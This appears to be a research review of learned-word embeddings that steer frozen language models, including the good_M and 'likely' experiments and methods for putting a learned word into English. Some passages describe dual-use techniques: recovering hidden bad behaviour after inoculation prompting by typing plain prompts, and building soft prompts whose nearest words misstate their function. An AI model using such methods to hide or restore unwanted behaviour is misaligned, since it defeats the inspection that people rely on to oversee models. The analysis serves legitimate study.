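At the start nothing has changed, so both terms equal −log σ(0), and the total is about 1.39. In the middle column, the chosen answer has gained 10 and the rejected one has lost 1. The first term becomes −log σ(0.2 × 11) and the second −log σ(0.2 × 10), so the total falls to about 0.23.

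In the last column, the log-probability of the rejected answer has fallen by 30 and that of the chosen answer by only 10. This column has the lowest DPO loss in the table, 0.018, but the highest total loss once the anchor term is added.

A gain of 10 means the chosen answer is about 22,000 times as probable as before. The actual changes in the first paper were probably much smaller, because Hewitt and colleagues stopped training once the loss had fallen by 0.2. If the probability of the rejected answer doesn't change, a gain of only about 1 for the chosen answer lowers the loss by that much.

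### Seven concepts with a known answer

In the follow-up paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with about four billion parameters. They took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied instructions, and had a stronger model answer each one three times with an added demand, such as "Be as concise as possible." These served as the chosen answers, and the rejected answers represented Gemma's default behaviour. They tested each word on 100 other questions.

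Their measure is the share of the gap that the word closes:

gap closed = (score with the word − score without it) / (score of the training answers − score without it)

A word that does nothing gets 0%, and a word that matches the training answers gets 100%. For the last three concepts in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Concept | Measure | Without the word | Training answers | With the word | Gap closed |
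|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | Words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
| Short text | Words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Using "like" | Share of all words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | Score, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | Score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

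On average, the words closed 92% of the gap, but only the word for refusal was close to that figure. Six words closed nearly all of the gap or slightly more than all of it, while the word for long text closed about a third. This limit may come from Gemma rather than from the word. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the word with a paragraph of English instructions to give exhaustive detail, the answers still closed only 39% of the gap.

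These are strong results for control, but they don't show that each word means only what its label suggests. A stronger model wrote the chosen answers, so the pairs could also differ in style or accuracy, and counting words or sentences wouldn't reveal whether the learned word reflects those differences too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that such differences can matter a great deal when training a whole model. They had GPT-4-turbo lightly revise Llama's own answers, and the best model trained with the revisions as chosen answers gained 7.65 points on a benchmark of hard questions. The best of five training methods gained only 2.45 when GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch. A preference pair gives the clearest training signal when the two answers differ in little besides the intended property. For Good_M, Gemma wrote both answers, so they don't differ in authorship, but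 they can still differ in many other ways.

A second set of tests did use Gemma for both answers. Hewitt and colleagues took five concepts, such as references to islands or payments, from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the researchers combined the three scores so that a zero on any of them gave a zero overall. Overall scores ranged from 1.54 to 1.91 with the learned words and from 1.72 to 1.92 with prompts that described the concept in English. The word for payments had the lowest overall score, with a perfect 2.00 for the concept but only 1.56 for following the instruction. It seems to have brought payments into answers but made them follow the instruction less closely.

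### Does the loss matter?

Hewitt and colleagues also trained the seven words with a simpler loss that makes the chosen answers more probable and doesn't use the rejected ones. This closed 70% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for APO-up. The two losses did about equally well on short text and single sentences, and the simpler one did slightly better on wrong answers. APO-up did better on the other four concepts: using "like" (103% against 30%), flattery (103% against 65%), refusal (95% against 79%) and long text (37% against 4%). The rejected answers may help most when a chosen answer is similar to an ordinary one. An answer full of "like" consists mainly of words Gemma would use anyway, and comparing it with a default answer isolates the difference.

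Researchers can also put examples in the prompt instead of training a word. Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma ten examples of a made-up word's use. This closed 46% of the gap on average across five of the concepts, while trained words closed about 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, closed 96% with examples. Training an embedding may therefore help small models most, because they are less able to work out a concept from examples.

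### New phrasings, negation and the size of the embedding

Each of these words was trained with only one sentence, "Give me a w answer." An embedding that works only in that sentence is more like a switch than a word. Hewitt and colleagues therefore retrained five of the words with ten phrasings of the request and six negated ones, such as "Give me a not w answer." For the negated requests, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

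They also noticed that training could make an embedding unusually large. The size of an embedding is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A norm far outside the usual range might make a word behave oddly in new contexts, so in a third version they added a penalty to the loss:

0.1 × max(norm − 1, 0)

The penalty is zero up to a norm of 1 and rises steadily above it. The table shows the average scores for the three versions.

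| Request | One phrasing in training | Many phrasings | Many phrasings and norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Other phrasings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| Negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two learned words together | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two learned words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 86% | 89% |

Words trained on one phrasing carried over to others fairly well, and training on many phrasings removed most of the remaining loss. However, the words trained on many phrasings were generally also trained for about ten times as many steps, and at least one of the test phrasings had appeared in their training. The table can't separate these effects. The norm penalty helped in most rows, but it cancelled the improvement when a request combined two words.

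The negation scores don't show that "not w" produces the opposite of w. For a single negated word, Hewitt and colleagues report 100 minus the percentage of the gap closed. A score of 76% means that asking for a "not flattering" answer, for example, still moved Gemma 24% of the way towards flattery. A score of 100% would mean only that negation had cancelled the word's effect, and a word that had no effect at all would get the same score. The opposite of short text or flattery is fairly clear, but the opposite of a model's own idea of a good answer could be a refusal, a mistake or a dull reply.

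### Letting the model write the word

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, lifted the restriction on writing the word, for a different purpose. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour under a prompt that asks for it, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt and shows it less without it. If the prompt is in English, any user can type it and bring the behaviour back, so Africa and Holmes used a learned word instead and removed it before deployment.

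The new word had two rows. The input row is the usual embedding, and the output row determines the word's score when the model chooses what to write next. (In models that use one table for input and output, the two rows are the same.) The output row lets the model use the word as a name, so the word could be trained on questions as well as requests. In some questions, the model saw an answer and had to name the behaviour in it or say whether the word applied. In others, it had to say which of two answers showed more of the behaviour, or which change would remove it. The training data paired answers with and without the behaviour. The loss made the correct reply more probable and included a norm penalty set at the typical norm for the model's vocabulary.

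Giving the new word an output row weakens the guarantee that the model is unchanged. If the new word has probability q at some point in a text, the probability of every other word there is multiplied by 1 − q. The other words keep their relative order, and the effect is negligible when q is tiny. Africa and Holmes removed the rows before deployment, which eliminates the effect.

Their pilot study is directly relevant to good_M. In 96 runs on two small Qwen models, they tested whether a model could use its new word to judge answers it had not seen in training. To pass, a word needed a score of at least 0.80 for how well the model separated answers with the behaviour from answers without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model also had to pick the same answer regardless of order in at least 60% of pairs.

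Words trained on the questions passed for every model and concept, although one of 18 repeat runs narrowly failed. Words trained only on "Give me a w answer", as in Hewitt and colleagues' basic method, failed in 11 of 12 combinations. Neither loss solved this problem, and APO-up did better than the simpler loss on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. Removing the norm penalty barely changed how well the models recognised the behaviour.

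The pilot used other models and concepts, and it didn't measure how well the failing words controlled what the models wrote. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to write a certain kind of answer on request without learning to recognise one. Good_M was trained only on requests, so even if it reliably makes Gemma write answers that Gemma rates highly, Gemma may not be able to say which of two answers is more good_M.

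Africa and Holmes also checked whether a word needs training at all. They ran two controls that skipped the word's training but kept every later step the same. In one, the new word got a random embedding with a typical norm. In the other, it got a copy of the embedding of "thing", which was also the starting point for the trained words. In both controls, ordinary typed text could bring the bad behaviour back. Typing "z" was enough for the random embedding on Qwen, and typing "thing" was enough for the copied one on Qwen and Gemma. With the trained word, in the tests on extreme sports and finance, none of 21 typed prompts raised the danger of the answers more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from "dangerous" instead of "thing" made the behaviour easier to recover in English.

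Africa and Holmes trained the word and then fine-tuned the model with the word in its prompt, so training the word was only part of the cause of their results. On two of the three models, some typed prompts had effects close to the trained word's until that second stage. Their random-embedding control can still be used with a frozen model. If a random embedding raised Gemma's ratings of its own answers as much as good_M does, the preference pairs would have contributed nothing. An embedding trained on scrambled preferences is a stricter control, because it is also trained.

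## Words trained on machine judgements: two experiments

Hewitt and colleagues trained two words on model-generated preferences. They trained good_M on Gemma's ratings of its own answers, and a later word, "likely", on how probable an answer is under Gemini, a stronger model. The second experiment helps in judging what the first could have found, because anyone with access to Gemini's probabilities can check which of two answers is more probable, while nobody can compute what good_M should mean.

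### The good_M experiment

Hewitt and colleagues ran the good_M experiment as a small proof of concept for a position paper. They took 50 instructions from LIMA and had Gemma 2B answer each one seven times. They then showed Gemma each answer with its instruction and asked it to discuss its thoughts before rating the answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For each instruction, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They left out any instruction whose seven answers all had the same score. Good_M therefore had at most 50 preference pairs, while each of the seven human-defined words in the follow-up had 2,100.

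Any difference in score was enough to make a pair, and the one pair that Hewitt and colleagues print has scores of 3 and 4. With ratings that bunch at 4, a one-point difference can easily be chance. A model with no preference, scoring the seven answers at random as in the earlier illustration, would still produce a pair for about 97% of instructions, compared with 61% if the scores had to differ by two points. Gemma presumably did prefer some answers to others, but the procedure had no step for separating those preferences from noise.

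Hewitt and colleagues trained the word by adding "Give me a response you think is good_M" to each instruction. They started from "Ensure" and stopped when the loss had fallen by 0.2, as they did for their length and diversity words, but they used a learning rate of 0.001, a twentieth of the rate for those words.

The loss could fall by that much even if the word captured little. Suppose, for illustration, that the rejected answer was a refusal in half of the pairs. If the word made those refusals about 150 times less probable and changed nothing else, the average loss would fall by 0.19. Training could then have stopped at a word that meant little more than "don't refuse".

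For the test, they asked for responses that were "extremely good_M" or "extremely not good_M". Neither phrase had occurred in training. Gemma wrote 50 answers to each kind of request, then scored them. The average score was 3.8 for "extremely good_M" and 3.2 for "extremely not good_M".

They also print one example of each. When asked for an extremely good_M tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote one that they call effusive and rich in its language, although the printed excerpt is only a heading and the start of an ingredient list. When asked for an extremely not good_M one, Gemma refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe or inappropriate recipes.

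### What the two averages support

The gap of 0.6 is probably not due to chance. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be 0.8 × √(2/50) = 0.16, and the gap would be nearly four times as large. This assumes the 50 answers were independent. Hewitt and colleagues don't say which instructions the answers came from, and if many answers shared an instruction, the standard error would be larger. It is also unclear whether the test used instructions from the training set.

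So the two requests very likely did lead to different scores, in the intended direction, which is some evidence of control. This doesn't show that asking for good_M answers raises Gemma's ratings, because the experiment has no score for answers written without any request. If Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 3.5, asking for "extremely good_M" answers would have raised the scores and the negated request would have lowered them. If they averaged 3.8, the whole gap would have come from the negated request. The second case is a serious possibility because Gemma has a strong tendency to give a 4.

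A few refusals would be enough to produce it. Suppose that a third of the answers to "extremely not good_M" were refusals that Gemma scored at 2, and that the rest were ordinary answers averaging 3.8. The overall average would be

(1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 3.8 = 3.2

which is the figure that Hewitt and colleagues report. These proportions are invented, and the paper has no count of refusals. But the illustration shows that the result is compatible with a word that has no effect on most answers.

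The results also include no score for the same requests with the English word "good". Gemma might well refuse, or write something poor, if asked for a response that is "extremely not good". The training request has the same problem, since "a response you think is" already points the model towards its own opinion. If the requests with "good" also scored 3.8 and 3.2, the embedding would have added nothing measurable.

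The negation results also have a more favourable reading. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained the word "~kidmode" in Mistral 7B, using chosen answers that suited young schoolchildren and rejected answers that were highly technical. Asked to explain natural language processing, the model gave a childlike answer with "~kidmode", a technical one with "not ~kidmode", and a longer, more technical one with "anti-~kidmode". This is a single example, but it suggests that negating a learned word can move a model towards the rejected answers. Gemma's lowest-scoring answers were often refusals, so if training on the pairs had given good_M its meaning, one would expect "extremely not good_M" to produce refusals. But a random embedding in the same sentence might also produce them, and nobody has reported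 trying one.

Gemma produced both the training scores and the test scores, which is necessary for a claim about Gemma's own ratings. But the result covers only scores under this rating prompt, which may not match Gemma's choices between two answers. Gemma also wrote every test answer in response to a request containing the word, so the experiment can't show whether good_M fits Gemma's ratings of answers by people or other models.

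### What reading the rated answers revealed

Hewitt and colleagues reached the clearest finding about Gemma's criteria by looking at the scored answers, without using the learned word. They noticed that Gemma tended to give low scores to answers that refused a request or disagreed with the premise of a question, even where this was warranted. This specific difference between Gemma's standard and a sensible human one would be useful to know for anyone considering Gemma as a judge.

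They print little evidence for it. In their example, the instruction asks why the stock market isn't dropping like a stone given all the bad news. The 23-word answer, which scored 3, says the premise is incorrect because markets typically react badly to bad news. The 61-word answer, which scored 4, says that correlation isn't causation and that other factors, such as corporate earnings, also move the market.

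Markets sometimes hold up under bad news, so the objection to the premise isn't clearly warranted, and a human reader might also prefer the second answer. The second answer is longer and more cautious, and it mentions some causes. Any of these differences could explain the extra point. The general claim rests on other pairs, which Hewitt and colleagues don't print or count.

Good_M is at least consistent with what Hewitt and colleagues saw, since the negated request produced a refusal. But it pointed to a criterion they had already found by reading. A learned word would be more valuable if it revealed a criterion that people had missed in the pairs, perhaps because the difference was slight in each answer and noticeable only across many. The experiment includes no such case. Hewitt and colleagues also don't analyse the comments Gemma wrote before each score, which might have given further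 hints about its criteria.

The first paper doesn't report the obvious next step, asking Gemma what good_M means. In the follow-up, Gemma describes its learned words, but only those for human-defined concepts, such as flattery and short text. Hewitt's later summary of the project, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, doesn't mention good_M. Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe its learned words, but they too had chosen the meanings themselves. There seems to be no published description of good_M by a model, and no published repeat of the test on a newer model.

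### A word for answers more probable under Gemini

The follow-up does contain one word whose meaning comes from a machine, "likely", which means that the answer is more probable under Gemini. Hewitt and colleagues trained it together with "short" and "numerical" (more numbers in the answer). They chose properties that conflict with one another. For example, a shorter answer usually has fewer numbers.

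The training data started from LIMA questions and reference answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For "short" and "numerical", the researchers asked Gemini to edit the reference answer to fit the word. For "likely", they sampled many more answers from Gemini to find ones more probable than the reference. They checked length by counting characters and numbers by counting digits. For probability, they divided an answer's log-probability by its length in bytes (a byte is roughly one letter) and required the result to be at least 0.03 nats higher than the reference's. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so a difference of 0.03 nats makes each byte about 3% more probable on average. Between two answers of 1,000 bytes each, this adds up to 30 nats, which makes one answer about ten trillion times as probable as the other.

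An answer made for one property often had another as well. The researchers then added training examples that asked for both, such as "Give me a numerical, likely answer", or for all three if the answer had all three. They trained the three embeddings jointly, so an example with two learned words in its request adjusted both words' embeddings.

"Likely" was much harder to learn than the other words. When Hewitt and colleagues optimized it alone, the loss fell by at most a tenth as much, so in joint training they gave ten times the weight to examples that used only "likely".

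They tested the words by checking whether Gemma's answer to each new question was shorter, more numerical or more probable with the learned words than its default answer. They compared this with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains five training examples of the requested combination. The table shows the share of answers that had each property. The last column gives the share that were more probable when the prompt contained examples instead of learned words.

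| Request | Shorter | More numbers | More probable | More probable (few-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.736 | 0.333 | 0.722 | 0.523 |
| numerical | 0.047 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.203 |
| likely | 0.628 | 0.287 | 0.667 | 0.281 |
| short + numerical | 0.395 | 0.891 | 0.551 | 0.217 |
| short + likely | 0.659 | 0.147 | 0.740 | 0.605 |
| numerical + likely | 0.039 | 0.767 | 0.244 | 0.109 |
| all three | 0.388 | 0.465 | 0.672 | 0.242 |

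When asked for a "likely" answer, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the learned word and 28% with five examples. This is a success for the method, because a preference over answers computed from another model's probabilities is hard to describe in English and apparently hard for Gemma to infer from so few examples.

For combinations, Hewitt and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the separate success rates, an average that is low if any one of them is low. With all three words it was 0.48, against 0.39 for few-shot prompting. The harmonic mean isn't the share of answers that had all three properties. That share was at most 38.8%, because only 38.8% of the answers were shorter, and the published rates don't rule out zero.

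### Does "likely" mean more than "short"?

The table also shows that asking for a short answer gave a more probable one 72% of the time, more often than asking for a likely answer did. Someone who wanted answers that are probable under Gemini therefore didn't need the word trained for that purpose. With few-shot prompting, too, asking for "short" (52%) worked better than asking for "likely" (28%). Short answers tended to be more probable even though the measure divides by length.

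The two words generally had similar effects. Answers were shorter 63% of the time with "likely" and 74% of the time with "short". The training data contributed to this, since by the paper's counts, 349 of the 603 training examples with "likely" in the request (58%) also had "short". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this overlap helped, because the word could acquire part of its meaning from short answers that were also likely.

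They argue that "likely" doesn't simply shorten answers, because only 4% of the answers to "numerical, likely" were shorter than the default. This is a good argument as far as length goes. Adding "likely" to "numerical" raised the share of more probable answers from 10% to 24% without making the answers shorter.

Adding "likely" did reduce the use of numbers, however. When it was added to "numerical", the share of answers with more numbers than the default fell from 97% to 77%. The share fell from 33% to 15% when it was added to "short", and from 89% to 47% when it was added to both words together. Digits are often hard to predict, so leaving them out could make an answer more probable. "Likely" may therefore mean something close to "short and without many numbers". A researcher could test whether it means anything more by comparing answers with the same length and number of digits, and checking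 whether the word still raises their probability.

If the word means only length and digits, it may still have captured two of Gemini's real criteria, because Gemini's probabilities could depend largely on them. But it could be a poor guide to which of two answers Gemini rates higher when they match on both.

This comparison was possible only because Hewitt and colleagues measured all three properties in every answer. If they had reported only the success rate for "likely", 67% would have looked like evidence that the word had captured Gemini's probabilities in general. The good_M results include only one average score for each request, so a similar substitution could have gone unnoticed there. For instance, the averages can't show whether "extremely good_M" answers were longer than usual, or whether length alone would explain their scores.

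"Likely" also carries a different kind of preference from good_M. Gemini's probabilities reflect what it tends to write as a generator, while Gemma's ratings are its judgements as a validator. Success with "likely" therefore shows that a word can carry some information about a machine-derived preference, but it isn't evidence about any model's standard of a good answer.

### How much one word can hold

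A model's idea of a good answer presumably has many parts, such as accuracy, completeness, tone and layout, and these may count differently for a recipe and a legal question. A single embedding is large enough for all this in terms of raw storage. The embedding of a new word in Mistral 7B has 4,096 numbers, as Park and colleagues note. At 16 bits per number, that comes to 65,536 bits.

A frozen model can also use a surprising amount of the information in such a vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes a method that trains a separate vector for each text, so that a frozen model given the vector will write out the text. A single vector was enough for 1,568 tokens. A written list of criteria for good answers would easily fit within that length.

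However, reproducing one fixed text is in one important way easier than applying a standard, because the vector has to work only for the text it was trained on, whereas good_M has to have the right effect on recipes, stock-market questions and everything else. It can do that only through computation that Gemma already has. The ordinary word "good" shows that one embedding can have different effects in different contexts, since a good recipe and a good apology have little in common. So a single learned word could in principle express a many-sided standard, if the model already has computation that the word can activate.

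The training data is a tighter limit. Each preference pair records which of two answers scored higher, so 50 pairs give at most 50 bits of information about the model's preference. The texts of the answers also influence training, but they don't show which of their properties mattered to the score. Many embeddings would fit 50 pairs about equally well, and training will tend to find one that uses whatever most easily separates the higher-scoring answers from the lower-scoring ones.

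Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one also makes it harder to learn how a model weighs different properties. One model might score answers as 3 × accuracy + 1 × warmth, and another as 1 × accuracy + 3 × warmth. Both prefer an accurate, warm answer to an inaccurate, cold one, so a researcher can't use that pair to tell which model produced the scores. The models disagree only when one answer is accurate but cold and the other is warm but inaccurate. The best of seven answers will often be both more accurate and warmer than the worst, because both properties raise the score. Such pairs have the clearest labels but are the least informative about the weights. Pairs with closer scores would be more informative, but the researcher would have to repeat the ratings to be sure of the labels.

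"Likely" may have been difficult for similar reasons. Gemini wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, and they may have differed in many small ways, with no single obvious property to learn. Gemma may also have no computation that tracks another model's probabilities. The small fall in the loss doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but neither depends on the size of the embedding.

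### When to use several words

If someone only wants answers that a model will rate highly, one learned word may be enough, even if it blends several qualities. This becomes a problem when they want one part of the standard without another. For example, a user might like the detail in good_M answers but want the model to refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary English can sometimes handle this, as in "good_M, but refuse if the request is dangerous". A second learned word is worthwhile when English doesn't reliably control the unwanted part, as when Gemma 2B failed to write long answers on request.

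Training several words can also help a researcher understand the standard. Having a separate word for "short" revealed the overlap with "likely". For good_M, a researcher could divide the pairs into those where the rejected answer is a refusal and those where both answers comply, and train one word on each group. If the second word still raised Gemma's ratings, the standard would include more than a dislike of refusals. If it had no effect, good_M probably reflected only that dislike. Fifty instructions would be too few for this test, but more would be easy to generate.

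However, the researcher has to guess the parts before dividing the pairs. Hewitt and colleagues could train "short" and "numerical" separately because they had a simple test for each, but no such test exists for a criterion that nobody has thought of.

Separate words may also work poorly together. Park and colleagues independently trained "~kidmode" and "~short", a word for answers under 50 words. Alone, "~kidmode" closed 69.2% of the gap between Mistral's default answers and the training answers. When a request contained both words, that figure fell to 23.4%, while the figure for "~short" fell only from 95.5% to 84.5%. Answers to the combined request also had the worst scores for accuracy and relevance. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since a child-friendly explanation needs some space, but the result shows that one word can remove most of another's effect. If a researcher split good_M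 into parts and the combination did worse than the original, it would be hard to know whether the parts were wrong or had interfered with each other.

Training the words jointly is one response to this. Another is to train a word for "and", as Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) do in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They first train one token for each of 15 properties of an answer, such as being in Spanish, being in capitals or having 50 to 70 words. The model stays frozen, and training adjusts each token until the model's output probabilities with the token match those with the equivalent English instruction. They then freeze these tokens and train an "and" token on pairs of properties, with a penalty for resembling any of the existing tokens.

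The "and" token still worked on combinations that included four properties held out of its training, and on combinations of three properties after training only on pairs. The paper reports better results with the tokens than with English instructions alone, and better results again with both together.

An "and" token of this kind might help to combine the parts of a model's standard, but all 15 properties have a definite test, and whether an answer meets a standard of quality is less clear-cut. There were also 50,000 prompts for each property, compared with 50 instructions for good_M. Most importantly, the method needs an English instruction to teach each token, so a word for a criterion that people can't yet describe would still have to be learned from preference pairs.

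## Getting a readable meaning out of the word

A learned word is a list of a few thousand numbers whose meaning nobody can read directly. Researchers have three main ways to put it into English. They can look up the ordinary words with the most similar embeddings, ask the model for synonyms, or ask the model a series of questions and have a second model summarise the replies. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's own account of a word self-verbalization. They check it by plug-in evaluation, replacing the learned word with the description and measuring whether the answers change in the same way.

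### Looking up the nearest words

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings u and v are is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of the two norms. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. A program can compute it for every word in the vocabulary and list the words with the highest similarity.

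Radevski and colleagues did this for their steering tokens on two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B, and most of the results were readable. The nearest word to the French token was "French", and the similarities between language tokens and the names of their languages were 0.44 to 0.52. The length tokens were nearest to numbers that matched their limits, such as "50" and "70". The "and" token worked well in prompts, but its nearest words had similarities of only 0.09 to 0.10, which is almost what one would expect from a random vector.

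The readable results are weaker evidence than they seem, because each property's token started as the average embedding of the words in its English instruction. Radevski and colleagues point out that the token for French began close to "French" and stayed fairly close.

Africa and Holmes trained a word on pairs of reckless and careful answers, starting from the neutral word "thing". On Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, the nearest ordinary word afterwards was still "thing", which gives no hint of recklessness. The trained embedding had moved far from "thing" on Qwen and Gemma but stayed close on OLMo, with a similarity of 0.77. However, the trained word may have had little meaning to find. Before the later fine-tuning, an English label for the behaviour raised the log-probability of the reckless answer relative to the careful one by 4 to 14 nats, while the trained word raised it by 0.6 to 1.6 nats on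 Qwen and not at all on Gemma.

The best-known warning about nearest words is older and concerns soft prompts, the trained embeddings that go in front of every input. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to train prompts that did one task while their nearest words spelled out something else. They used GPT-2, an early language model, and added a second term to the usual loss:

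total loss = task loss + γ × distance from the target text

The distance is the average squared distance between the prompt's embeddings and those of the words in the target text, and γ was 0.01. The experiments used five classification tasks and 62 target texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. On four of the tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the target text by at least 94%, and accuracy was within about 2% of that of the best prompt of the same length. On the fifth, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. With one prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, the model rated film reviews, although the nearest words formed a line of computer code.

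Making the nearest words describe the task correctly didn't help either. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, whether the text was a true description or irrelevant.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each word in the vocabulary is surrounded by a region of vectors that are closer to it than to any other word. The region contains infinitely many vectors, and the model's later layers can turn small differences between them into large differences in output.

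This shows that misleading neighbours are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them, since the search began at the embeddings of the target text and penalised any movement away from them. The search was also harder with very short prompts. With only four embeddings, prompts that kept their accuracy had less than 60% overlap with the target text. Khashabi and colleagues didn't test a single embedding, which is all a learned word has. But the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, and today's small models are larger than the largest GPT-2. We therefore don't know whether a single word's neighbours could mislead this badly.

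A more ordinary problem is that the nearest words may mean nothing. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that the words nearest to trained prompts read as gibberish, and that replacing the trained embeddings with those words loses the whole gain in performance. The paper's explanation is that a trained embedding usually lies far from every vocabulary word, so replacing it with the nearest one discards most of its information.

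Nearest words also leave out what the model does with an embedding after looking it up. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) therefore has the model describe in words the hidden states it computes from a soft prompt. The descriptions were often accurate, and became more faithful as the prompt's performance on its task improved. If the same holds for learned words, a word like good_M, trained briefly on a few noisy pairs, could be among the hardest to describe.

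### Asking the model for synonyms

Hewitt and colleagues ask the model in ordinary language what the learned word means. The table shows how they build a prompt for synonyms, where w is the learned word.

| Part | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Before you answer, give a list of 5 synonyms for w." | Asks about the word |
| Extra sentence (optional) | "I'm trying to understand your behavior." | Varies the context |
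| Training request | "Give me a w answer." | Uses the word exactly as in training |
| Forced opening of the reply | "Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for w:" | Makes the model begin the list |

The researchers write the forced opening, and Gemma continues from there. This stops Gemma from ignoring the question or replying that it doesn't know the word. Because the opening is part of the input, it can contain the learned word, which Gemma can't write. The opening presupposes that the word has synonyms, though it doesn't favour any particular one, so Gemma has to list something even if nothing in its computation amounts to knowing what the word means.

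It is surprising that a model can answer such questions, since the training data contains only examples of the behaviour and no descriptions of it. Hewitt and colleagues relate this to out-of-context learning, in which a model trained to behave in some way becomes more likely to describe that behaviour correctly. Here the model is frozen, so a correct description of a learned word has to come from how the model processes the new embedding.

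Some of Gemma's synonyms were ones a person might have chosen, such as "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy" for the word trained on long answers. But for the word trained on wrong answers, it listed "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro".

Many of the odder synonyms, such as "solitary" for the word for using "like", probably come from the starting word, which in that case was "single". The word for flattery also began as "single", and Gemma gave "unmatched", "unique" and "individual" as synonyms, which could mix praise with singleness. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for single sentences also began as "accurate". In one reply about it, Gemma introduced an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested", although the request had contained only the learned word.

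This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn something new from the synonyms. Hewitt and colleagues knew what each word should mean, so they could disregard "solitary". If Gemma gave "precise" as a synonym for good_M, a researcher would need to find out whether it came from the preference pairs or from the starting word. Retraining the word from several unrelated starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would help distinguish these two sources.

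### A questionnaire and a second model

One synonym can't express much, so Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire with twelve questions. It covers synonyms for the word, what answers of that kind are like, the sentiment with which Gemma will respond, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Each of these four topics has three versions of its question, one plain and two with an added sentence about wanting to understand Gemma's behaviour or Gemma as a language model. Gemma has to continue from an opening that suits the question, such as "Okay, w responses are characterized by" or "Here's an instruction that would cause my behavior:".

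The replies vary widely in quality. Asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma once replied that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is close. In another reply, it said it would be friendly, helpful and clear. When asked for an instruction that would cause the behaviour, it once proposed answering every question with a random word from a list that included "banana" and "bicycle". Another time, it described a philosophical chatbot called Zenith.

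Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma almost the same questions without the learned word, gave both sets of replies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had it write a single instruction. The replies without the word describe Gemma's ordinary answers, so Gemini could compare the two sets to find what the word changes. The instruction for wrong answers combined several of the replies, calling for a tone that was either enthusiastic and confused or unhelpful and brief, and for random words or strings of characters instead of coherent explanations.

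### Plugging the description back in

To test a synonym, plug-in evaluation changes one word of the training request, as in "Give me a lengthy answer." To test a long description, it replaces the request with Gemini's instruction. The score is again the share of the gap between Gemma's default answers and the training answers that the prompt closes. The last column of the table is the long description's score minus the learned word's score.

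| Concept | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym | Description minus word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% (detailed) | 24% (voluminous) | +3 |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% (exact) | 58% (identical) | +5 |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) | 86% (statement) | 0 |
| Using "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% (solitary) | 5% (single) | −71 |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% (unmatched) | 33% (unparalleled) | −3 |
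| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% (ineffective) | 44% (nonfunctional) | −19 |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% (small) | 24% (tiny) | +24 |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% | −9 |

(The figure of −1% for "detailed" may be a slip. It corresponds to answers of 773 words, but the paper's full list of synonyms gives 733 words, which would make it −6%.)

On average, the long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 25% for the first synonym Gemma gave and 39% for the best one. The 25% is high largely because of one synonym, "statement", for the single-sentence concept. Without that concept, the average would be 15%. The 39% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers could pick the best synonym only after testing the whole list.

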